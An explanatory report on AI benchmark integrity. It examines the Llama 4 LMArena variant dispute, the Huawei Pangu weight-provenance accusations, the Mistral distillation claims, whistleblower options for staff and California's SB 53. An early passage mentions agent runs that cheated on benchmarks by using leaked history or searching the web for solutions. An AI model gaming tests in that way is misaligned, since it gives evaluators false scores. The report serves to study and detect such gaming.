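The number of logs to read depends on how rare the problem is. If a share q of successful runs is affected, a random sample of n logs from those runs will include at least one affected run with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten logs are usually enough when q is 25%, as in the IQuest case. When q is 1%, ten logs will include an affected run only about 10% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance. This may be why the SWE-bench team read so many logs without noticing its bug. For rare problems, it is more practical to search every log automatically and have a person check the flagged runs. The tester should also read some unflagged runs, since the search will miss cases, as Shao and colleagues' judge did.

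The coding company Poolside did much of this for its Laguna models. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks the company used were vulnerable, either through leaked history or through web searches for solutions. Poolside removed the leaked history and offered its repairs to the benchmarks' makers. It then checked all its runs with an automated judge, followed by a manual review, and reported no "significant" cheating. The number of suspect runs would be more useful, because readers could then calculate the lower score.

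If the original score is s and a share f of the successes is suspect, the lower score is s(1 − f). If s is 81.4% and f is a quarter, this gives the 61% above. The lower score is deliberately strict because it counts every suspect success as a failure, even though the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. If the two scores are far apart, the tester can rerun the suspect tasks in a repaired environment, preferably along with the rest of the benchmark so that every task gets the same treatment.

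Testers should also say which tasks they left out. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 don't run reliably on its systems. It calculates that omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but expects a much smaller effect because other models have solved 11 of the 16. Epoch also provides a public log viewer and a dated list of changes to its setup. When it upgraded the harness and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it re-ran the key models and left the older results out of its default chart.

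## The Llama 4 launch of 2025 and the account given in 2026

Outsiders could explain IQuestLab's inflated score within days because they had the run logs. The dispute over Llama 4, which Meta released on April 5, 2025, has lasted much longer because most of the evidence is inside the company. Critics accused Meta of advertising a score from a model it didn't release and of training on test questions. Meta's launch post supports the first accusation. The second comes mainly from an anonymous forum post, and Meta denies it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, described the results as "fudged a little bit", but his explanation fits only the first accusation.

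### Who made Llama 4

Meta had two AI organisations in early 2025. FAIR, its research laboratory, had developed the first two Llama models. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, reports that GenAI, a newer organisation for AI products, then took over the work and mostly sidelined FAIR. GenAI's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, led the Llama 4 release. LeCun had co-founded FAIR, and its head was Joelle Pineau, whose resignation critics linked to the affair.

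GenAI was under pressure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and DeepSeek was offering a strong competing open-weight model. The Verge cites a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because the model fell short of internal expectations. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta privately tested on the voting site LMArena in March.

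### The rating of 1417

On April 5 Meta released the weights of two models, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post disclosed that the rated model was experimental, but not that it was unavailable to customers. Readers who took the claim at face value were therefore combining the released model's price with the experimental version's rating.

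Meta also published a chart of models' LMArena ratings against their prices. According to FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, a critical blog post, the chart left out Gemini 2.5, which was rated about 20 points above Llama. The lead was small, but without Gemini, Llama was at the top of the chart.

According to VentureBeat, Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, noticed that the chart used a version of Maverick "optimized for conversationality" and called the results fake. Real voters rated that version, so "fake" is too strong if it means that nobody measured the results. But their rating was a poor guide to the model Meta was offering.

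LMArena responded about two days after the launch in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It identified the variant as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena also published more than 2,000 battle results and promised to test the version Meta had put on Hugging Face.

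The Decoder reported that this version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, ranked 32nd on April 12. It was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

This comparison is the best evidence in the case, because the same site tested both variants with the same pool of voters within weeks of each other. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference, since the gaps between neighbouring models were often small. Early hosting faults may also have hurt the released model's results. Neither factor seems enough to explain a fall from second place.

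The published battles give some idea of what voters had liked. FastML describes the experimental variant as "yappy" and mentions an answer that used family reunions to explain part of how a language model works. Lambert complained of the emojis and juvenile character of the variant Meta had advertised, but found the released model "quite smart", with a reasonable tone.

Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules, according to The Verge. LMArena had displayed a rating for a model the public couldn't get, and it tightened its policy only afterwards. That makes LMArena partly responsible for the confusion, but Meta alone decided to put the rating in its launch post.

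### How the released models did elsewhere

The released Maverick was a respectable model but not a leading one. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time. It scored 73% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50% for an open-weight Meta model from July 2024.

Other results were much worse. In an independent run of aider polyglot, a benchmark of 225 coding tasks, Maverick scored only 16% (plus or minus about 5 points), well below the older DeepSeek V3. Results like this made people suspect that Meta had trained on the benchmarks in its launch table, since a model that has memorised test questions does well on those tests and poorly elsewhere. But the same pattern will appear if a developer publishes only its model's best results, or if the model is bad at the kind of coding in that test.

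Meta's claim that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once was also hard to rely on. The launch post discloses that Meta had trained the model with a limit of 256,000 tokens. Meta's evidence included a test of finding particular facts in very long texts. FastML points to an early outside test of story comprehension in which Llama 4 did remarkably badly with long texts. Both results can be right, because finding one fact is much easier than following a whole story.

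Meta also claimed that Behemoth, its largest model, outperformed GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Behemoth was still in training and Meta hadn't released it, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

### The anonymous post

The accusation about test sets appeared the day after the launch on 1Point3Acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America. Its author claimed to be a researcher in Meta's GenAI organisation. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives a translation, in which the author makes four claims:

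1. After repeated training, the internal model was still far behind the best open models.
2. Company leaders suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, so that the results would look acceptable. If the team missed a deadline at the end of April, Meta might stop investing.
3. The author had submitted a resignation and asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report.
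4. The author had heard that Meta's vice-president of AI resigned for the same reason.

The second claim is about a suggestion, and the author calls the practice unacceptable without explicitly saying that the team carried it out. The post could therefore be genuine even if Meta never trained on a test set.

Some of it fits what was publicly known. The Information had reported the delays, and Meta had scheduled LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers, for April 29, which makes an end-of-April deadline plausible. But a hoaxer who followed the news could have known or guessed both. The request about the technical report was also hard to check. According to AINews (2025), a machine-written digest, Meta had published only a blog post at launch, so outsiders had no author list to check it against.

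VentureBeat called the post unverified and reported that many readers doubted it. AINews also mentions a Reddit commenter who claimed to have heard from a Meta employee about problems with blending benchmark datasets into post-training. The employee might be a second source, or the commenter might be repeating the post. The datasets might even be the benchmarks' own training sets, which would be legitimate to use. The post and the comment justify asking Meta questions, but they are weak evidence that it cheated.

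### Joelle Pineau's departure

The claim that a vice-president had resigned became stronger as the post spread. In Neowin's translation, the author has only "heard" about the resignation, but in the version that circulated on Reddit, which FastML reproduces, the author states it as fact. Neither version names anyone, but readers connected the resignation with Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research.

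Pineau announced on April 1, four days before the launch, that she would leave at the end of May after eight years at Meta, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The date alone doesn't disprove the rumour, since an executive who objected to the scores might well resign before they came out.

Pineau's stated reasons for leaving count against the idea that she resigned over Llama 4. She told Goldman that "the time was simply right for me personally to refocus my energy", and that she remained very enthusiastic about Meta's AI work. Her announcement expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers. She also promoted Llama 4 on the weekend of its release, which would be odd if she had resigned over it. Departing executives often keep their complaints private, so none of this proves that she didn't.

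Pineau's job also makes the story less likely, because FAIR didn't build Llama 4. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, many of them from FAIR. The complaints in the article are about FAIR's lack of computing power and Meta's turn from research to products, not test scores. The rumours were also inconsistent, as another popular Reddit post claimed that Meta had fired her.

### Meta's replies

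Al-Dahle replied on X by April 7 to the claim that Meta had trained on test sets, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed unfinished deployments for the uneven quality that users reported. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that the public versions would need several days of adjustment.

This is a common problem with new open-weight models. Each hosting company runs the weights on its own software, where a bug or a wrong prompt format can lower the scores. Even FastML, which is otherwise hostile to Meta, notes that the Llama 4 models scored better once Artificial Analysis had adjusted its prompt format. Al-Dahle's explanation was therefore at least partly right. But it doesn't explain the LMArena score of 1417, because Meta had submitted a different model there. The Decoder reported that testers saw large differences from the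 LMArena version even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Gabriel described the LMArena model as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". These statements acknowledge that the LMArena model was a custom variant, but they don't explain why Meta advertised its result alongside a model that hadn't achieved it.

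According to DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, a repost that contains some factual errors, Licheng Yu also denied that the team had overfitted to test sets, meaning tuned the model to the test questions. Yu was a research manager who had led part of the post-training for both Scout and Maverick. A named person who worked on the training is a better witness than an anonymous one, but Yu and Al-Dahle both had their own work to defend.

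Al-Dahle didn't address in his denial whether a manager had proposed using test sets. A company can also sincerely deny training on test sets and still have done so by accident, as the makers of Soofi S later did with GPQA. Llama 4's training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens, so it could easily have included some test questions.

Outsiders can't check the training data themselves, because Meta had not disclosed which public datasets it used, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* of December 2025. Testing the model for memorised questions would neither clear Meta nor show intent.

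### LeCun's account in January 2026

LeCun left Meta after more than a decade to start his own company, and discussed Llama 4 in a Financial Times interview in early January 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had fudged the results by picking a different model for each benchmark to get higher scores.

LeCun's explanation of "fudged" describes flattering selection, though the word alone could mean anything up to invented numbers. His explanation doesn't involve putting test questions in the training data, which is a separate practice. LMArena has no fixed answer key to memorise, because visitors write the prompts and choose the winner. Citing the interview as proof that Meta trained on test sets therefore adds an accusation that LeCun didn't make in it.

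It's less clear how many benchmarks LeCun meant. If Meta used the chat variant on LMArena and the released Maverick for everything else, that alone would count as using different models for different benchmarks, and his statement would add little to what Meta disclosed in 2025. If the other scores also came from a mixture of variants, that would be new and more serious. Running the released weights on those benchmarks under Meta's settings would help show which is true, but only if the tester could rule out hosting faults.

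LeCun probably wasn't a direct witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama. He also had reasons to be critical, because he regards language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence, his new company is building an alternative, and he disliked Meta's new reporting structure. These concerns hardly matter for his claim about the use of different variants, which Meta's launch post and LMArena's statement support. They matter more for the parts of his account that outsiders can't check.

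LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. He added that many people had left and that others would follow. In June 2025 Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Wang took charge of a new laboratory for Meta's most advanced models and technically became LeCun's boss.

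The reorganisation fits LeCun's account, but Zuckerberg may have been at least as unhappy with the model itself, which had disappointed many users. His anger, if LeCun described it correctly, suggests that he hadn't approved the use of different variants in advance, though it could also have been a reaction to the bad publicity.

Meta's next model release, Muse Spark, came about a year after Llama 4. A 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI looked back at "the Llama 4 stumble", described Meta's culture as "metrics-obsessed", and voiced a suspicion that the new model's scores still overstated its real-world usefulness. This commentator's judgement of a later model adds no evidence about what happened in 2025, but it suggests that Meta hadn't fully regained readers' trust.

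### Where each allegation stands

| Allegation | Evidence | Meta's answer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1417 rating belonged to a variant Meta didn't release | Meta's launch post, LMArena's statement, and the released model's rank of 32nd | Gabriel: Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants" | Established |
| Meta tried many variants on LMArena before the launch | Singh and colleagues attributed 27 to Meta | Gabriel's statement is consistent with it | Well supported, but the count is approximate and the gain unknown |
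| Meta also mixed variants across its other benchmarks | One possible reading of LeCun's statement | Al-Dahle's and Gabriel's 2025 statements don't address it | Open |
| Leaders proposed mixing test sets into post-training | The anonymous post and second-hand talk on Reddit | Al-Dahle denied the training but didn't mention a proposal | Unproven |
| Meta trained on test sets | Poor results in some outside tests, which have other explanations | Al-Dahle and Yu denied it | Unproven, and hard to check without the training data |
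| A vice-president resigned over it | Hearsay in the post, and the date of Pineau's announcement | Pineau gave personal reasons and praised Meta's AI work | Unsupported, and at odds with her statements |
| The released models were worse than Meta advertised | The LMArena retest, 16% on aider polyglot, and poor results on long texts | Al-Dahle blamed unfinished deployments | Largely true, though hosting faults explain some of the low scores |

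Records of the post-training data, or managers' messages about it, could settle the two claims about test sets, but Meta controls those records and messages. Without them, the most useful new evidence would be an account from a named member of the GenAI team of which datasets the team used and who chose them.

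## Why staff object, and what they can do

The people who run a developer's tests know which results it dropped and which variant it used, but they rarely discuss this in public. The developer sets their deadlines, pays them and puts their names on its reports, which gives them reasons to go along with a doubtful score. But in 2025, accusations by self-described insiders at Huawei and the French company Mistral became public. Outside tests lend some support to part of the accusation against Huawei, while the one against Mistral is still largely untested.

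### The pressures on staff

There is good evidence that AI companies pay staff partly in shares and race each other to launch models. Evidence that these pressures changed a particular score is much weaker and comes mostly from anonymous accounts.

Pressure to meet launch dates is well documented. The Information reported that Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4. Fortune (2026) linked stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout to the upheaval at Google DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August. A team that is already late has less time to re-run a suspicious test, but missed deadlines don't show that anyone cut corners on testing.

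The most detailed description from inside a company is *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"), an anonymous letter from July 2025 also known as the "True Story of Pangu". Its author claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu language models. According to the letter, teams received "task orders" with goals and deadlines. To meet them, staff gathered in Suzhou for weeks at a time, lived in hotels and worked Saturdays.

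Evidence for internal score targets is weaker. The letter describes a model that improved Huawei's internal scores by about ten points on average after a short period of training. Managers assumed the gain came from an advance in algorithms, and the lab responsible received commendations and bonuses. If this is true, Huawei rewarded the scores without finding out where they came from. The anonymous post about Llama 4 also describes pressure to reach acceptable results by a deadline. Neither author published a document stating a target.

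Both cases involved rivalry between teams. Meta's GenAI organisation had sidelined the company's older laboratory, FAIR, before Llama 4. At Huawei, the letter's author belonged to a group called the "fourth column" and accused a separate small-model laboratory of taking the group's data, code and credit. Rivals have a reason to check each other's results, which can help expose a bad score, but managers can easily dismiss their objections as envy.

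Employees' pay is also tied to company value. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes share packages that can make early employees billionaires. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. An employee with shares could lose a lot of money if a disappointing launch lowered the company's value. This is a plausible reason to keep quiet about a score, but there is no public evidence that it has changed any score.

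Authorship puts a different kind of pressure on staff, because researchers vouch for the reports that carry their names. The Pangu author called having signed some of Huawei's technical reports a lifelong stain. The author also complained in the letter that a limit on the number of authors excluded people who had done technical work, while some who had contributed nothing were listed. A long list of authors is therefore weak evidence that many people checked the results.

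### What an objector can do

The easiest option is to ask for another run. That is often enough to fix an honest error, such as a wrong token limit. IQuestLab's re-run, for example, reportedly corrected its inflated coding score within days. A re-run costs money and may delay the launch. It can also make the problem worse if the team publishes the higher of the two scores, so the team should agree in advance which run will count.

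A written objection takes little more effort and creates a dated record. It should name the score, the disputed setting and the result under the alternative, so that a manager can check the problem without having to trust the objector. If the company publishes the score anyway, the managers who received the objection can't credibly claim later that they didn't know. The objector may get a reputation for being difficult, and keeping a private copy may break confidentiality rules. The Pangu author didn't quote internal records for fear that Huawei's information security staff would find out.

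Staff can also refuse authorship, which lets them stop vouching for a report without accusing anyone. But they lose credit for their other work on the model, and readers won't notice the missing name. Refusing is easiest before publication. The Pangu author had agreed to be listed, not expecting Huawei to dare to release the models openly, and asked to be removed only after the dispute began. The Llama 4 post described a similar request.

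Going to another internal channel, such as the compliance office or the board, can bring in people who don't depend on the launch and may have the authority to stop a misleading claim before customers see it. The objector risks angering their own managers, and the complaint may fail if senior managers also benefit from the score. According to the Pangu letter, team members wanted to tell compliance that colleagues had used a rival's model, but managers stopped them. The author presents the claim that managers intervened as hearsay.

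Resigning quietly ends a person's involvement and usually protects their career. It doesn't correct the score, and the company loses someone who might have prevented another bad score. The Pangu author wrote that many of the best people had left for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other competitors.

Resigning publicly attracts far more attention, especially when the person gives their name. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People who make public accusations may face legal action and find it harder to get another job. How far the law protects them depends on the country and on whom they tell.

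An anonymous accuser may keep their job for a while, but readers have less reason to believe them. Details that would prove the accuser's identity also help the employer find them. The Pangu author named laboratory directors and described the office buildings in Suzhou, and later reported that Huawei was probably investigating and drawing up lists of names. An employer who identifies the accuser may dismiss them, so they can lose their job just as if they had resigned publicly, while persuading fewer people.

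### Huawei and the 0.927 correlation

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Part of such a model consists of many smaller networks, only some of which process each token. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered commercially because China was looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips as the United States tightened export controls (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

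On July 4 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a trained model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and continues training from there. Upcycling is a legitimate way to save computation if the developer discloses it and follows the original model's licence.

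The analysis compared how the weights vary from layer to layer. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, Yoon and colleagues took the four weight matrices of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly tokens influence one another. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gave them four curves per model, with one value σₗ for each layer l. They then rescaled each curve to

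(σₗ − m) / s

where m is the curve's mean and s its standard deviation, and calculated the correlation with the matching curve from the other model. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves have exactly the same shape.

The four correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known common origin, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one. The curves remained very similar even after changes such as upcycling.

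The method behind the average correlation of 0.927 reduces each matrix to a single number, so two models with different weights can have similar curves. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that 93% of the weights are the same. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that critics raised this objection at the time.

The result is more convincing if independently trained models rarely match this closely. Suppose that 90% of derived models would score this high, and that a reader initially gives the accusation a 10% chance of being true. The reader should raise that estimate to about 83% if 2% of independent pairs also score this high, but only to 50% if 10% do. Twelve models, most from the Qwen family, are a small sample for estimating the true rate.

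### Later tests and Huawei's denial

A separate test at Wuhan University also pointed to Qwen. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a measure that doesn't change when someone disguises copied weights by rescaling or reordering them. Among the models they compared, Pangu Pro MoE was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a model derived from it. They called this a potential connection that needed further evidence.

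*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) lists Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin. Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models with different starting points could develop similar attention features if they trained on the same data, although their weights did not match overall. Similar training data might therefore explain part of the resemblance between Pangu and Qwen. But Yoon and colleagues also found very similar curves in the feed-forward networks, another part of each layer.

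Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. They built a public tool that combines HonestAGI's measure with three others, and it made no false matches on 107 pairs of unrelated models. Because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, it reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. That is also a sensible way to describe the evidence about Pangu.

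Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on July 5. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Reuters couldn't find out who was behind HonestAGI, and Alibaba did not immediately comment. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

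HonestAGI had also found a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Huawei acknowledged using parts of other open-source models' code and said it had marked them as the licences required. This reasonably explains the notice but not the correlation, because reusing code is different from reusing trained weights.

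Two different measures link Pangu Pro MoE to the same Qwen model, so a common origin seems more likely than not. The measures can't show who copied the weights, if anyone did, or whether senior managers knew. The model's benchmark scores could be correct even if the weights were copied, but it would then be false to claim that Huawei had achieved them by training from scratch. Huawei could probably settle the question by releasing saved copies of the model from the beginning of its training.

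### The Pangu letter

The anonymous letter appeared on July 6, the day after Huawei's denial. Its author wrote that the small-model laboratory had built three models from competitors' work:

- a 135-billion-parameter model from Qwen 1.5 110B
- Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B
- a 718-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek-V3

Some of these claims are specific enough to check. The author wrote that the laboratory had presented the 135-billion-parameter model as an improvement on an older Pangu model, although the old one had 107 layers and the new one 82. The new model's code supposedly still used the name Qwen. Anyone with the weights could count the layers and compare them with Qwen's. According to the letter, Huawei had given this model to customers, so people outside the company may be able to do this.

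Other claims are much harder to check. The author had heard from colleagues that the laboratory deliberately trained Pangu Pro MoE on bad data to remove traces of Qwen. The author acknowledges that some of the letter's content is second-hand, and the letter includes no internal documents.

The letter's author doesn't accuse everyone at Huawei, and insists that the fourth column did train another two models, with 135 billion and 718 billion parameters, from scratch. This claim makes the letter more believable than a blanket accusation, but it also defends the author's own team against a rival. The author clearly resented the small-model laboratory, though people who have seen misconduct often resent those responsible.

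HonestAGI's analysis doesn't independently confirm what the letter says about Pangu Pro MoE, because the letter's author had read the analysis before writing. The letter's claims about the other two models are a better test of the author's knowledge, since HonestAGI hadn't examined those models. Huawei's July 5 statement came too early to answer those claims.

The letter names Wang Yunhe, by then the director of Noah's Ark Lab, as the former head of the small-model laboratory. Wang left Huawei in 2026 after nearly nine years. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that Wang founded an AI-agent start-up. The article gives no reason connecting the departure to the accusations, so it is not evidence for or against them.

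### The Mistral email

In August 2025 a former Mistral employee sent colleagues a mass email accusing the company of distilling its latest model from DeepSeek, according to *European OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Alleged DeepSeek Distillation and Fabrication*. Distilling here means training the model on answers from DeepSeek's model. Mistral had allegedly presented the result as a success for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. The employee also alleged that the company had misrepresented benchmark results.

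The accusations about the model's origins and its benchmark results are separate. A distilled model can earn its benchmark scores honestly, but a company that hides the distillation is still misleading people about how it achieved them. Misrepresenting results could mean anything from choosing favourable settings to inventing numbers. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results*, a short AI-generated summary, doesn't identify the benchmarks or describe how Mistral misrepresented them. It also includes no reply from Mistral and no technical test of the claims.

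In June 2025, before the employee's allegations, the independent analyst Sam Paech found that Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 produced very similar outputs, according to BestHub, which misdates the allegations to 2024. This supports the suspicion of distillation, but Paech may have tested a different model from the one in the email. BestHub also reports that Susan Zhang, a researcher at DeepMind, criticised distillation, while Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, defended it as legal.

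A comparison like HonestAGI's can't detect distillation, because a model that learns from another model's answers doesn't inherit its weights. Comparing the models' outputs can help, but Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. Two companies may also have collected the same AI-written text from the web without knowing its source.

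*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models' outputs by measuring how often they gave particular one-token answers. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own, matched a Qwen model about as closely as two copies of the same model usually match. But the method placed an NVIDIA model closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, although NVIDIA had openly built it from Llama. Heavy later training had apparently hidden its origin.

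Mistral's training records would be much better evidence, but outsiders can't see them. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero points for disclosing how it collects training data from the web. The distillation claim is therefore plausible but unproven. The benchmark claim has even less support, because the published accounts don't specify a score that anyone could check.

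### Departures over other matters

News reports about researchers leaving AI companies can make unrelated complaints look like a pattern. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, objected that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His objection supports the view that competition puts pressure on AI companies, but Huamani reports no complaint about misleading benchmark scores.

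Lun Wang, who left Google DeepMind in May 2026, criticised benchmarks themselves. Wang wrote that "we're good at evaluating the models we have" but that researchers are much worse at evaluating future ones. Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won’t Save Us* describes this as a warning that current tests can't properly assess the risks of models as they develop.

A fixed benchmark contains only tasks its makers thought of in advance, so it can easily miss a new and dangerous ability. This is a serious problem even when a developer reports every score correctly.

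### How to weigh an insider's allegation

Six questions help readers judge an allegation. The table applies them to the Pangu letter and the Mistral email.

| Question | Pangu letter | Mistral email |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone confirmed who wrote it? | No, though it contains details that colleagues could check | Reports describe a former employee, and colleagues received the email |
| Did the author see the events? | Partly, by the author's own account | Unclear |
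| Are the claims specific enough to check? | Yes, for the origins of three models | Partly for distillation, but not for the benchmark results |
| Are there documents? | None | None in the published accounts |
| Might the author have another motive? | Rivalry with the accused laboratory | Unknown |
| Do independent results agree? | Weight comparisons support the claim about Pangu Pro MoE | One comparison of outputs, possibly of a different model |

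Independent results deserve the most weight because they don't depend on the author's honesty. Documents come next, if someone can show that they are genuine and complete. Confirming the author's identity shows that they had access, but an honest employee can still misunderstand what another team did.

Motive matters most for claims that nobody can check. It shouldn't count much against an allegation that others have confirmed, and a company denying the allegation has a motive too. Readers should also judge each claim separately, because evidence that Pangu Pro MoE shares its origin with Qwen doesn't prove that someone blocked a report to compliance.

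The number of public accusations is a poor measure of how common misleading scores are. If an engineer notices a wrong setting and a manager agrees to a re-run, the company publishes the corrected score and outsiders never learn of the objection. Public cases therefore overrepresent objections that companies failed to deal with. But many people who fail to get a score corrected also stay silent. The Pangu author asked departing colleagues whether they would expose what was happening. One replied that it would be a waste of time and might make life worse for those who stayed.

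## The law on staff who speak up and on false performance claims

Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows that the coding score in its launch table came from a variant the company never released, much as Meta's LMArena rating for Llama 4 did. The engineer wants to report this without losing their job. As of December 2026, the main American law written for AI staff offers little protection, because it deals with catastrophes. Older whistleblower laws are more useful, but the engineer usually needs good reason to believe that publishing the misleading score also broke the law.

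### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, so the law may not protect staff at many other AI companies.

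Even at a frontier developer, the special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this wording could cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but one who runs ordinary coding benchmarks may not.

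A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

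An inflated coding score would probably meet neither condition. Exaggerating how well a model writes code doesn't endanger 50 people, and SB 53 bans false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, its management and, for large developers, compliance with their own published safety frameworks. Investors' losses wouldn't change this, because the law doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

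A false dangerous-capability result could be different. Suppose the company reports that its model gives little help with biological weapons, but tested a variant with stronger safeguards than the one it released. That report could be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mix-up of variants might not break the law. Evidence that managers knew about the switch would weaken that defence.

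Cybersecurity tests fall between these two cases. If a company relies on a coding or hacking benchmark in its risk assessment, a false score might count even though it also appears in a sales table.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each false statement, but only if it is a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, staff tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General must report on those tips every year from January 2027, so there is no official count yet.

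According to the National Law Review, covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

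### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the better option for the engineer with the coding score. It protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 leaves it in place. The engineer could report the launch table to a government agency as deceptive advertising, which federal law prohibits, and wouldn't have to prove the violation first.

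The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the law for excluding contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, and for capping the state's fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. That amount is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, so an employee's own lawsuit for damages is the more serious threat.

### Other states and the proposed federal law

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and Sayidali and colleagues describe the states' laws as patchy. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York also protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, but an inflated coding score is not such a danger.

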